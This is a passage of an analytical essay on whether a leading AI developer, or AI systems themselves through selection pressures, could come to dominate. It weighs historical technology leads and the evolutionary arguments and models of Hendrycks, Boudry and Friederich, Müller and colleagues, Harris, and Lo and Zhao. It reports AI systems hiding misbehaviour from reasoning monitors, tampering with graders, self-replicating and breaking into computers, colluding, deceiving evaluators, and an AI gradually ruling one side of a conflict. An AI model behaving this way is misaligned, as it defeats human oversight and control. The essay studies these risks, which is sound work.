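These gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. Bostrom dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got only part of its power from fusion, but the gap of 36 months fits the more advanced bomb of 1955. For ICBMs, he uses the dates when missiles entered service, which put the United States first. The Soviet Union was first by test flights, having flown an ICBM successfully in August 1957, 15 months before an American one first covered its full range.

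Whether gaps of this length would matter in AI depends on how fast AI improves. Bostrom reasons that if a project went from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks, it would almost certainly finish before its nearest rival had started. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. Today's AI developers are several months apart, which is well within the range of gaps in the table.

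The table probably makes leads look shorter than they usually are. Both superpowers were spending heavily to catch up with each other, and countries with less money took much longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, and China first launched a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union. The table also omits the race to the Moon, because the Soviet Union never landed anyone there. American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter did so in 2017.

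A list of famous races also leaves out leads that were kept hidden. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics who didn't know about this work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. AI may resemble this case more than it resembles the atomic bomb, since a new algorithm doesn't require a new factory or test site that a spy could photograph.

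But the list leaves out technologies where being first hardly mattered. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power. Even a very long monopoly can have modest effects. According to Bostrom, China kept silk-making secret for over two thousand years, on pain of death, and profited from the trade without gaining control over its customers.

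### Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution

Industrialisation gave Britain a much longer lead and is the main precedent for the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Forethought's estimate that AI could raise the American share of world output to about 70 per cent is based on an eightfold rise in Britain's share. In its January 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the White House asks whether AI might cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one that separated industrial countries from the others. It calls AI's future impact uncertain and focuses on what it can measure now, such as each country's AI investment and use.

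The eightfold figure is too high for the Industrial Revolution itself. The best-known long-run estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put the United Kingdom's share of world output at 1.1 per cent in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700 and 9.0 per cent in 1870. The share rose eightfold from 1500, more than two centuries before the first factories, but only roughly tripled from 1700. If American output grew as much relative to the rest of the world's as British output did between 1700 and 1870, the American share would rise from 25 per cent to about 52 per cent, barely above the half that Davidson's argument requires.

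Britain's lead looks larger in manufacturing. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that its share of the world's manufacturing rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880. All such figures are rough, since historians have to reconstruct output that nobody recorded at the time.

Britain's industrial strength gave it a great advantage over countries that had not industrialised. Its steam-powered gunboats helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, after which it took Hong Kong and forced open Chinese ports. But it could not dominate the other strong states. It did not stop Germany from uniting in 1871, for example, or the United States from becoming a continental power.

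British governments tried to stop the technology from spreading. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate to work abroad until 1824, and the export of many machines remained illegal until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised how British cotton machinery worked, and helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island. By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain, and by 1913 so was Germany.

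Many countries that started further behind lost more ground. ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, estimates that income per person was about 5 times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today. The 1800 figure can only be a guess, but the economist Lant Pritchett found a similar pattern in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), with the richest country having about 9 times the income per person of the poorest in 1870 and about 45 times in 1990. Japan, South Korea and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technologies developed elsewhere, but many countries did not.

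ChatGDP gives several reasons why AI could repeat this pattern. One is that machines save less money where wages are low. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, a company in Seattle saves $15,000 by replacing a worwho costs $65,000. A company in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would lose $48,000 by replacing one who costs $2,000. The robot also needs reliable electricity and people who can repair it. New technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet arrived there about six years later than in rich countries, according to research that ChatGDP cites. But the same research found a widening gap in how much countries use a technology after it arrives.

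The Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for an AI leader leaving poor countries far behind, but a much weaker one for the United States or China leaving the other behind. Both countries already have engineers, factories and money, as Germany and the United States did when they overtook Britain.

### Whether inventing a technology matters less than using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power has depended more on spreading a technology through the whole economy than on inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he tests this against the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. These take decades to raise a country's productivity, and the country with the most people trained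 to adapt them to ordinary businesses gains the most.

In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American companies' use of machine tools across many industries and to a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan made most of the world's memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

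The theory rests on only a few transitions between leading powers, and each has other possible causes. The United States, for instance, had far more land and people than Germany. The theory also explains economic power better than military power. The atomic bomb changed world politics without any ordinary business adopting it, and an AI tool for breaking into an enemy's networks could do the same. Training engineers may also matter less if AI can do their work of adapting the technology to each business. The country that invented the best AI might then spread it through its economy much faster than electricity spread.

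### Conquest by small forces

In all of these cases the leader was already a powerful state, but Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that a very small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, even with only somewhat better technology. His examples were the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later captured the capital of the Aztec empire, a state of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

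Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, suggests that the invaders combined better weapons with better strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests. An AI system might similarly need only a modest advantage. It could advise one group of people in a conflict with others and gradually become the real ruler of the winning side.

Historians give much of the credit to the invaders' local allies, so a small force did not defeat an empire by itself. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault. Many of these warriors were fighting to end Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and also recruited allies. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists these divisions alongside Spanish guns, horses and boldness. An AI system could also exploit divisions among people, so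 the role of local allies doesn't undermine the comparison with AI.

Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as military resources and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, which led to the civil war. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the outcome mainly to disease, native disunity and steel weapons.

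Kokotajlo replied to commenters that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and played no part in Albuquerque's victories. The survivors of an epidemic would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men many times, but counting them understates the damage, because an epidemic can kill rulers and generals and leave nobody to organise a defence. Albuquerque's victories are also less impressive than the essay implies. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the rival trade route through the Red Sea.

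The conquerors failed more often than Kokotajlo allowed for. He thought it unlikely that he had just picked lucky cases, because they came from the same region and period and had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. A Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese in 1521. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land from the Spanish for centuries.

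Where the Spanish did win, they ruled for about three hundred years. They took over the government, land and labour of the people they had conquered, who then had no state of their own that could catch up. The United States did nothing like this to the Soviet Union, which kept its scientists and factories throughout the American nuclear monopoly.

### What changes when a technology can improve itself

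The Industrial Revolution had a weak form of the feedback that might drive an intelligence explosion. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for more steam engines, and machine tools made better machine tools. But people still had to invent each improvement, and people like Slater could take what they knew to another country. An atomic bomb contributed nothing to the design of the next one. The lengths of these past leads therefore show how quickly human engineers caught up with each other, and are weak evidence about how long a lead would last if AI did most of the leader's research.

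Past cases are useful mainly as evidence of what a leader needs besides the technology. To force the Soviet Union to submit in 1948, the United States would have needed more bombs, more bombers and better maps, which it did not get until the 1950s. Advanced AI might shorten such a delay by helping its owner find targets, design weapons and run factories, but there is no historical basis for estimating by how much.

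Exploiting a technological lead also requires leaders who are willing to act. Truman was reluctant largely because the bomb would kill so many civilians. Bostrom points out that a much greater lead could remove this obstacle, for example if a country could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. A president who refused to bomb Moscow in 1948 might have pressed that button. An AI system making the decision itself might not share a human leader's aversion to killing or to gambling everything on one attempt.

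## The argument that selection favours AI systems that look after themselves

Dominance through selection would not require any person or AI system to decide to use an advantage, whereas every leader in these historical cases had to make that decision.

### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), new members must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differences in fitness). None of this requires genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and it is easy to think of examples at several levels:

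| What gets copied | Variation | Inheritance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | People give the same model different instructions | They reuse and edit instructions that worked | How many agents run on a set of instructions |
| Weights | Developers adjust a model in different ways | A new version starts from the old weights or learns from the old model's answers | How many later models descend from it |
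| Training recipes | Developers choose different data, designs and rewards | They reuse methods that gave good results | How many later models use the recipe |
| Deployed copies | Copies have different memories, tools and permissions | A new copy gets the settings of an old one | How many copies run, and for how long |

In an appendix, Hendrycks adds the stricter condition that the trait must be part of why some variants leave more successors. If a secretive model sells well only because it is cheap, secretive models will become more common only until somebody offers an open model at the same price. If it sells well because its secrecy hides its mistakes, an equally cheap open model won't end the trend.

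### How quickly a variant can spread

Suppose each copy of a variant leaves *a* copies in the next generation, and every other system leaves *b*. If the variant's share of the population is *p*, its share in the next generation is *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The odds, meaning the ratio of copies of the variant to other systems, are easier to follow because each generation multiplies them by *a*/*b*.

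A variant that starts at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99. If its copies grow 20 per cent faster per generation than the rest, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 each time:

| Generation | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 50 | 99% |

With an advantage of only 2 per cent, the variant would need about 232 generations to make up half the population. How long a generation lasts depends on what people copy. Twenty-five generations would take more than 12 years if each is a new model released every six months, but about half a year if people copy and adjust a set of instructions every week.

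This arithmetic assumes that every copy inherits the trait perfectly. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a more general rule called the Price equation:

Change in the average of a trait = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *z′* is the average among its offspring, *f* is its fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures how the trait changes between parents and offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

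Developers can use that last term to work against selection. If they test every new copy of the variant in the table and remove the trait from more than one in six, the trait dies out despite its advantage, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they remove it from one in ten, the trait settles at 40 per cent of the population, and with one in twenty it settles at 70 per cent. Developers can therefore prevent a bad trait from spreading without perfect control, as long as they correct it faster than it spreads.

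### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks reasons as follows:

1. Competition between companies and between armed forces selects among AI systems.
2. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

To show how competition could do this, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking the AI's work because doing so seems a waste of money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep checking have higher costs and lose business. Similarly, generals who are sure they will lose a war unless they give their AI more autonomy might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it.

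Hendrycks also cites the history of game-playing programs as evidence. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself several games in the 2010s, was more capable and much harder to understand. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency to get better results, but not that they have been selecting for selfishness.

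Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of its own. Similarly, an AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes get better results. An AI that is hard to switch off will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. People will also adopt an AI that seems useful but isn't, if they can't tell the difference.

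Animals do cooperate, so Hendrycks considers whether the same causes would make AIs kind to people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but people might eventually have nothing to offer a far more capable AI. Animals may also help relatives, but AIs have more in common with one another than with people. Groups whose members help each other may outcompete other groups, but a group made up only of AIs might do better than one that includes people. These arguments are strongest if AIs no longer need people. For now, people supply the chips, the electricity and the customers, so an AI that helps them gets a lot in return.

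Hendrycks claims that once Lewontin's conditions hold, only the intensity of selection remains in question. Selection would be intense if AI systems changed quickly, differed widely and competed hard. But the conditions guarantee only that selection will favour some trait, which could be honesty or a low price. Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly, applying it to an AI that leaves people jobless by automating their work, even if the AI has no concept of a person. Selection could easily favour selfishness in this sense without producing an AI that resists its owners.

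### Why no AI has to want to survive

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. This behaviour evolved without planning, because flukes that happened to affect ants in this way left more offspring. Selection could similarly favour AI systems that plead not to be turned off. People may be reluctant to delete such a system, whether or not it feels anything. If developers then build on the models that people kept, pleading will become more common.

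A different argument, known as instrumental convergence, concerns a single AI that can plan. Whatever its goal, the AI is unlikely to achieve it once switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The AI must have a goal and understand its own situation, but it could be the first of its kind. Selection can act on systems without that understanding, but only in a population and over several generations.

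The two arguments also lead to different predictions. We would expect a planner to try to protect itself, or at least its goal. Selection favours whatever spreads the design, which may include copies that sacrifice themselves for other copies. A model that always accepts being switched off might also spread widely because customers trust it. Hendrycks points out that seeking power can even reduce fitness, and that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

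Different evidence would therefore support each argument. If an AI schemes to avoid deletion in a test, that is evidence that capable planners seek survival. To support Hendrycks's argument, researchers would have to show that designs that are harder to remove are becoming more common for that reason.

### People do the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks by asking for a formal model. Building one would require specifying what makes one AI spread faster than another and how strongly people can counteract this, both of which Hendrycks's paper leaves open.

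People also influence this selection, because they decide which AI systems to build, buy and delete. They could select for good behaviour, as breeders have with dogs, most of which are friendly. Hendrycks replies that people who compete choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would otherwise prefer. He adds that an AI may behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars produced low emissions only when inspected, and that once an organisation depends on an AI, it may be too late to choose differently.

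The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the most careful case against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and that breeding has often produced meek, obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people control its breeding, but if it escapes their control and reproduces by itself, it goes feral and is again subject to blind natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection.

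They also point out that AI development differs from ordinary evolution because engineers make large changes deliberately and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes lines of descent. They reply to Hendrycks's point about tests that an AI has no reason to hide its selfishness unless it is already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want. They also don't think that competition must make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became safer too. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 had exposed its poor security.

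But passengers notice plane crashes and know which airline to blame, whereas no comparable accident warns a company that keeps renewing its contract for an entrenched accounting agent. The agent is domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition because the company controls every copy, yet such renewals may favour the agents that are hardest to remove. Charles Darwin described a similar process, "unconscious selection", in which breeders change a species just by keeping the animals they like. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that market competition will produce AIs with an instinct to dominate, but their argument is weaker against a gradual loss of control that no buyer intended.

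### The exchange over "Evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the journal *PNAS*. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but the three authors are much less reassured by it. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, not feral*, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

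Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field, but developers select AI for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this will make AI better able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without getting harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't create a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can program and find weaknesses in networks has skills that would help it escape if it ever had a reason to.

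The biologists also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, suppose developers can remove an obvious form of the harmful trait from a fifth of new copies, but a well-hidden form from only a tenth. The developers will see the obvious form, which they can measure, die out, but the hidden form will spread to 40 per cent of the population.

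Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI very hard to eradicate, but does not agree that it would end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a real catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reader added that feral dogs keep much of the temperament that people bred into their ancestors, so feral AI might stay fairly docile at first. These comparisons are reassuring if the contest is slow and the sides are roughly equal, but less so if one side can improve very quickly.

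Another dispute concerns open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think that a model's developer may select for docility while social media platforms select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacks. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes produce many breeds, so AI as a whole is less likely to turn selfish. This fairly answers the claim that one kind of AI will prevail, but a single dangerous breed could still do great harm.

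In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare disasters. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. But AI can act on a much larger scale. Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in 10 million tasks. It has a 99 per cent chance of completing a test of 100,000 tasks without such a failure, but if its copies do 100 million tasks a day, they will fail disastrously about ten times a day.

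The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. The behaviour still removes one obstacle to feral AI. For selection to take over, the copies would also have to find computers to run on, avoid deletion for many generations, and differ in how well they did both.

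Boudry doubts that today's language models deceive the way animals do. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from fooling birds because its genes then spread. According to Boudry, a language model has no such benefit because its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. But if people choose which models to keep by how good their answers look, a model that hides its mistakes is more likely to become the basis for the next one.

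Both sides agree that blind selection among AIs would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody wants them to. The two sides disagree about how close this is, and neither has a way to measure it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a reproducible test of when a system can evolve enough to need special controls.

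### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris's April 2026 paper supplies some of the mathematics that Hendrycks's argument lacked. In Harris's model, each AI designs the next generation, and a design's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give it. Unlike a living thing, which differs only slightly from its parents, an AI may be completely different from the one that designed it, so Harris represents evolution as a branching tree in which no design appears twice.

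In the long run, a design's success depends on its descendants as well as on itself. Suppose design A earns enough computing power for three copies of its successor, but each of its descendants produces only one successor. Design B produces only one successor, but each of its descendants produces two. In the fifth generation, A has 3 descendants and B has 16. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a design's descendants its lineage exponent.

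Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because AIs might keep designing worse successors. Harris rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then concentrates on the highest value the AIs can reach. Even a tiny η is enough. If only 1 per cent of a very fit design's successors start such a line, and the line grows twice as fast as its competitors, it makes up for that hundredfold handicap in seven generations. This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's point about large jumps, since selection can still work if some designs last.

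Whether selection benefits people depends on what they reward. Suppose an AI's fitness is its real ability plus whatever it gains by misleading the people who judge it. An honest AI with an ability of 10 has a fitness of 10. One with an ability of 9 that gains 3 by deception has a fitness of 12, so it leaves 20 per cent more copies each generation. Even if it starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will outnumber the more capable honest AI after about 25 generations. An AI with an ability of 10 that could deceive equally well would outcompete both. Harris proves that when deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution selects for both ability and deception.

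In this model, traits that benefit people persist if they correlate with fitness. The correlation needn't be perfect, provided there is a limit to how much harm an AI can do. Without such a limit, a rare disaster could outweigh all the benefits, even in a population of the fittest AIs.

Harris suggests giving out computing power according to objective results, such as the score on a well-defined computational task, instead of people's opinions. That would help with work that a computer can check, but much of what people want from AI is hard to score, and AIs can also attack the scoring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs and the possibility that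 they change how they design successors in response to people's behaviour. It assumes that people keep control of the computers.

### A model of AIs that depend on people

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would need us. In a November 2026 paper, Lo and Zhao examine when that would be true. In their model, an AI either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to copy itself. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed.

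Even if AIs need people, alignment spreads only if people direct their help to the AIs that helped them. If helpful AIs make people richer and people then build more data centres for every AI, the selfish ones benefit just as much without having given up anything to help.

This could happen after a failure. AIs of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. People may then restore those that have been useful. In a simple model, an AI that helps people leaves one copy in a normal generation and a self-directed AI leaves two. In one generation out of ten, a fault stops every AI. People restore each helpful AI, which then leaves one copy, and abandon the rest. The table shows how much a lineage grows over ten generations, depending on how often its members help. In the last column, a fifth of the self-directed AIs also recover.

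| Share of members that help | Growth if only helpful AIs recover | Growth if a fifth of the others recover too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 102 times |
| 20% | 40 times | 71 times |
| 50% | 19 times | 23 times |
| 100% | 1 time | 1 time |

If people restore only the helpful AIs, a lineage does best when 20 per cent of its members help. Helping slightly reduces a lineage's success in every normal generation but saves it in a bad one. If more than about 18 per cent of the self-directed AIs also recover, the lineage does best when none of its members help. The result is the same whether those AIs recover because people misjudge them or because they repair themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that their model has a threshold for how accurately people must judge AIs and another for how well AIs can manage alone.

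People can also reward helpful AIs in normal times, for instance with extra computing power. Lo and Zhao find that this can make a lineage fully aligned if the rewards are large and accurate enough. This condition resembles the rule in biology that animals help relatives if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Here accuracy takes the place of relatedness, so the worse people are at telling the two kinds of AI apart, the larger the reward has to be.

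Alignment may not last even if it starts out as the better strategy. AIs may get better at restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can help only a small fraction of them. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort from the person who does it while everyone shares the benefit. As fewer people check, AIs have less reason to be helpful, which makes checking even less worthwhile.

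Partial alignment may also be too little to prevent human decline. Selection might favour a lineage that helps people 20 per cent of the time when they need help 50 per cent of the time. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer AIs, so AIs gain less by helping them. In the model, this can end in human extinction if AIs can grow without people. If AIs can't restore themselves, the loss of human help eventually shrinks the AI population too, and some people survive.

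Strict control doesn't fully solve the problem. If the penalties for self-directed behaviour are too weak, AIs ignore them, and if they are too strong, AIs benefit from looking aligned or evading control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Alignment that depends on control also fades once the control ends, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

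The model fits today's AI only loosely. Developers keep backups, so a fault rarely destroys a lineage. People also decide every day which models to pay for, not only after a failure, so they have more influence than they have in the example. Much of the danger in Lo and Zhao's results comes from their assumption that self-directed AIs harm people more as their numbers grow, but an AI that spent its resources copying itself might merely be wasteful.

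Cowen now has formal models to examine, but their predictions depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The most important is the difference between how fast a self-serving AI spreads and how fast a helpful one does. While people still choose which AIs to copy, the helpful one could well spread faster.

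## What happens when AI agents compete, and whether one kind wins

Researchers have begun to run small versions of the competition these models describe. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let AI agents earn money by answering arithmetic questions, and replaced those that went bankrupt with altered copies of the most profitable ones.

### A market for arithmetic

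Each market had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The researchers started with one short prompt and had the model rewrite it for each agent. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and had no calculator.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for each wrong answer. Another charged it 1 unit for every token it wrote and did not fine mistakes. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of a survivor picked at random from the five most profitable. In a neutral version without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and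 copied others at random, which kept the copying and rewriting but took away selection. They ran each version ten times.

Under these rules, an agent broke even in the first market if it was right 80 per cent of the time, and in the second if it wrote 100 tokens per answer. The average agent started far from both levels. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 20 original agents survived or had descendants in the final round, and what share of the final population came from the most successful one.

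| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants | Largest founder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so the market that charged for tokens also selected for wrong answers. By the end, prompts in that market included lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them how the market paid or whether their answers were right.

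Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, perhaps because Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, though the rise was not statistically significant. Selection may therefore explain only 27 points of the rise to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome any such tendency, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral version. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Both replaced about two agents per round, so a difference in turnover can't explain this.

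The experiment is good evidence that selection can spread a harmful trait that nobody rewarded, and this took only about 50 replacements per run. It is much weaker evidence that real markets will do the same. Companies do pay for tokens, but a customer who checks the arithmetic will stop buying wrong answers, so the result applies best to work that nobody checks. The agents also did not compete for customers, since each earned its 100 units whatever the others did. The trait that spread, giving quick wrong answers, made the agents useless. It fits Hendrycks's broad sense of selfishness, but an agent like that is not hard to switch off.

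The result may also depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another and the more successful half survived each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral version, so the copying step might have caused some of the change.

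### Agents that change without being replaced

Agents can also change through experience. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers deducted 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They then gave the model up to five rounds of easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool, and recorded its results in its prompt.

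After five rounds, one trained version used the tool on 17 per cent of hard problems, down from 57 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The original model's accuracy fell less, from 55 to 50 per cent, so the version with extra training ended up less accurate. It had learned a habit from five easy problems that helped on other easy problems but hurt its performance on hard ones.

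In another test, eight agents each decided whether to collude. If at least four did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20 per cent and the others' capital stayed the same. Training against collusion reduced the collusion rate from 77 per cent to 36 per cent at best. But in one run with agents trained this way, five colluded in the first round. After seeing that collusion was profitable, seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures made collusion less common.

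No agent in these tests died or was copied, so the change came from learning and imitation rather than selection among agents. The models' weights stayed the same, and deleting the record would presumably have undone the change. If people copied a successful agent together with its memory, the change would last, and selection could then act on what agents had learned.

### When one kind drives out another

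Selection can make a trait common without leaving one system in charge, because one kind of agent wins only if it also drives out the others. For example, every accounting agent on the market might become hard to remove while a hundred rival companies still sold their own.

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two kinds living on the same limiting resource cannot both last in a stable setting unless they are exactly equal. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* on the same food. Each did well alone, but when they shared a tube, one always replaced the other.

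An AI agent can drive out a rival by having lower costs, without attacking it. If agent A can cover its costs at $3 a task and agent B needs $4, both can make money while customers pay $5. As more copies of A enter the market, the price falls towards $3. B loses money once the price drops below $4. Even a small difference in cost is enough to drive B out if nothing else changes.

Lo and Zhao prove a similar result for their model of AI lineages. The type with the highest long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers every other type, provided it is present at the start. But this takes a very long time if its advantage is small. If the better type starts with one copy for every hundred of its rival's and has an advantage of 1 per cent, it needs at least 460 generations on average to catch up. At one new model every six months, that is 230 years, and the market would surely change in that time.

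### What keeps several kinds going

Gause found that another pair of *Paramecium* species could live together, because one fed mostly near the bottom of the tube and the other higher up. AI systems can divide a market in the same way. Some customers want the best model for hard problems, others want a cheap one for routine work, and some governments want one that no foreign supplier can withdraw. Each of these niches can support a different winner. Niches based on ability or price would disappear if one model became both the best and the cheapest at everything, but those based on distrust between governments would probably last longer.

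Several kinds can also last if being rare is an advantage. Attackers, for example, have more to gain from finding a flaw in a widely used system. Suppose that each copy of A leaves 1.2 copies per generation and each copy of B leaves 1.0, but that attacks reduce these numbers by 0.4 times each kind's share of the market. When A has 75 per cent of the market, it leaves 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 copies and B leaves 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so neither gains on the other. If attacks reduce the numbers by only 0.1 times the share, A takes the whole market. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, being common is an advantage, because colluding is worthwhile only when enough others do it. Network effects also favour whichever kind is common, and this sort of advantage pushes a population towards uniformity.

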